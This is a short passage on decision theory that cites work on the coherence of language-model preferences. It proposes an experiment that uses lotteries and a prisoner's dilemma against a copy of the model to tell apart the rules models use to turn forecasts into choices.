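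In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models' preferences are coherent by asking the models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models' choices were more consistent and fitted a utility function more closely, including when the options were lotteries. They didn't test choices against copies, and Kundu and colleagues didn't test whether their models' preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms.

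An experimenter could first ask a model to rank the four lotteries that Ada and Bea face, with dice determining the results, and many others like them. The model would then state how likely it thinks a copy of itself is to cooperate if the model itself cooperates and if it defects, before playing the dilemma against that copy. If two models ranked every lottery by the same expected utilities and gave the same two probabilities, but only one of them cooperated, neither incoherence nor different forecasts could explain the difference. The most likely remaining explanation would be that they used different rules for turning those forecasts into a choice.
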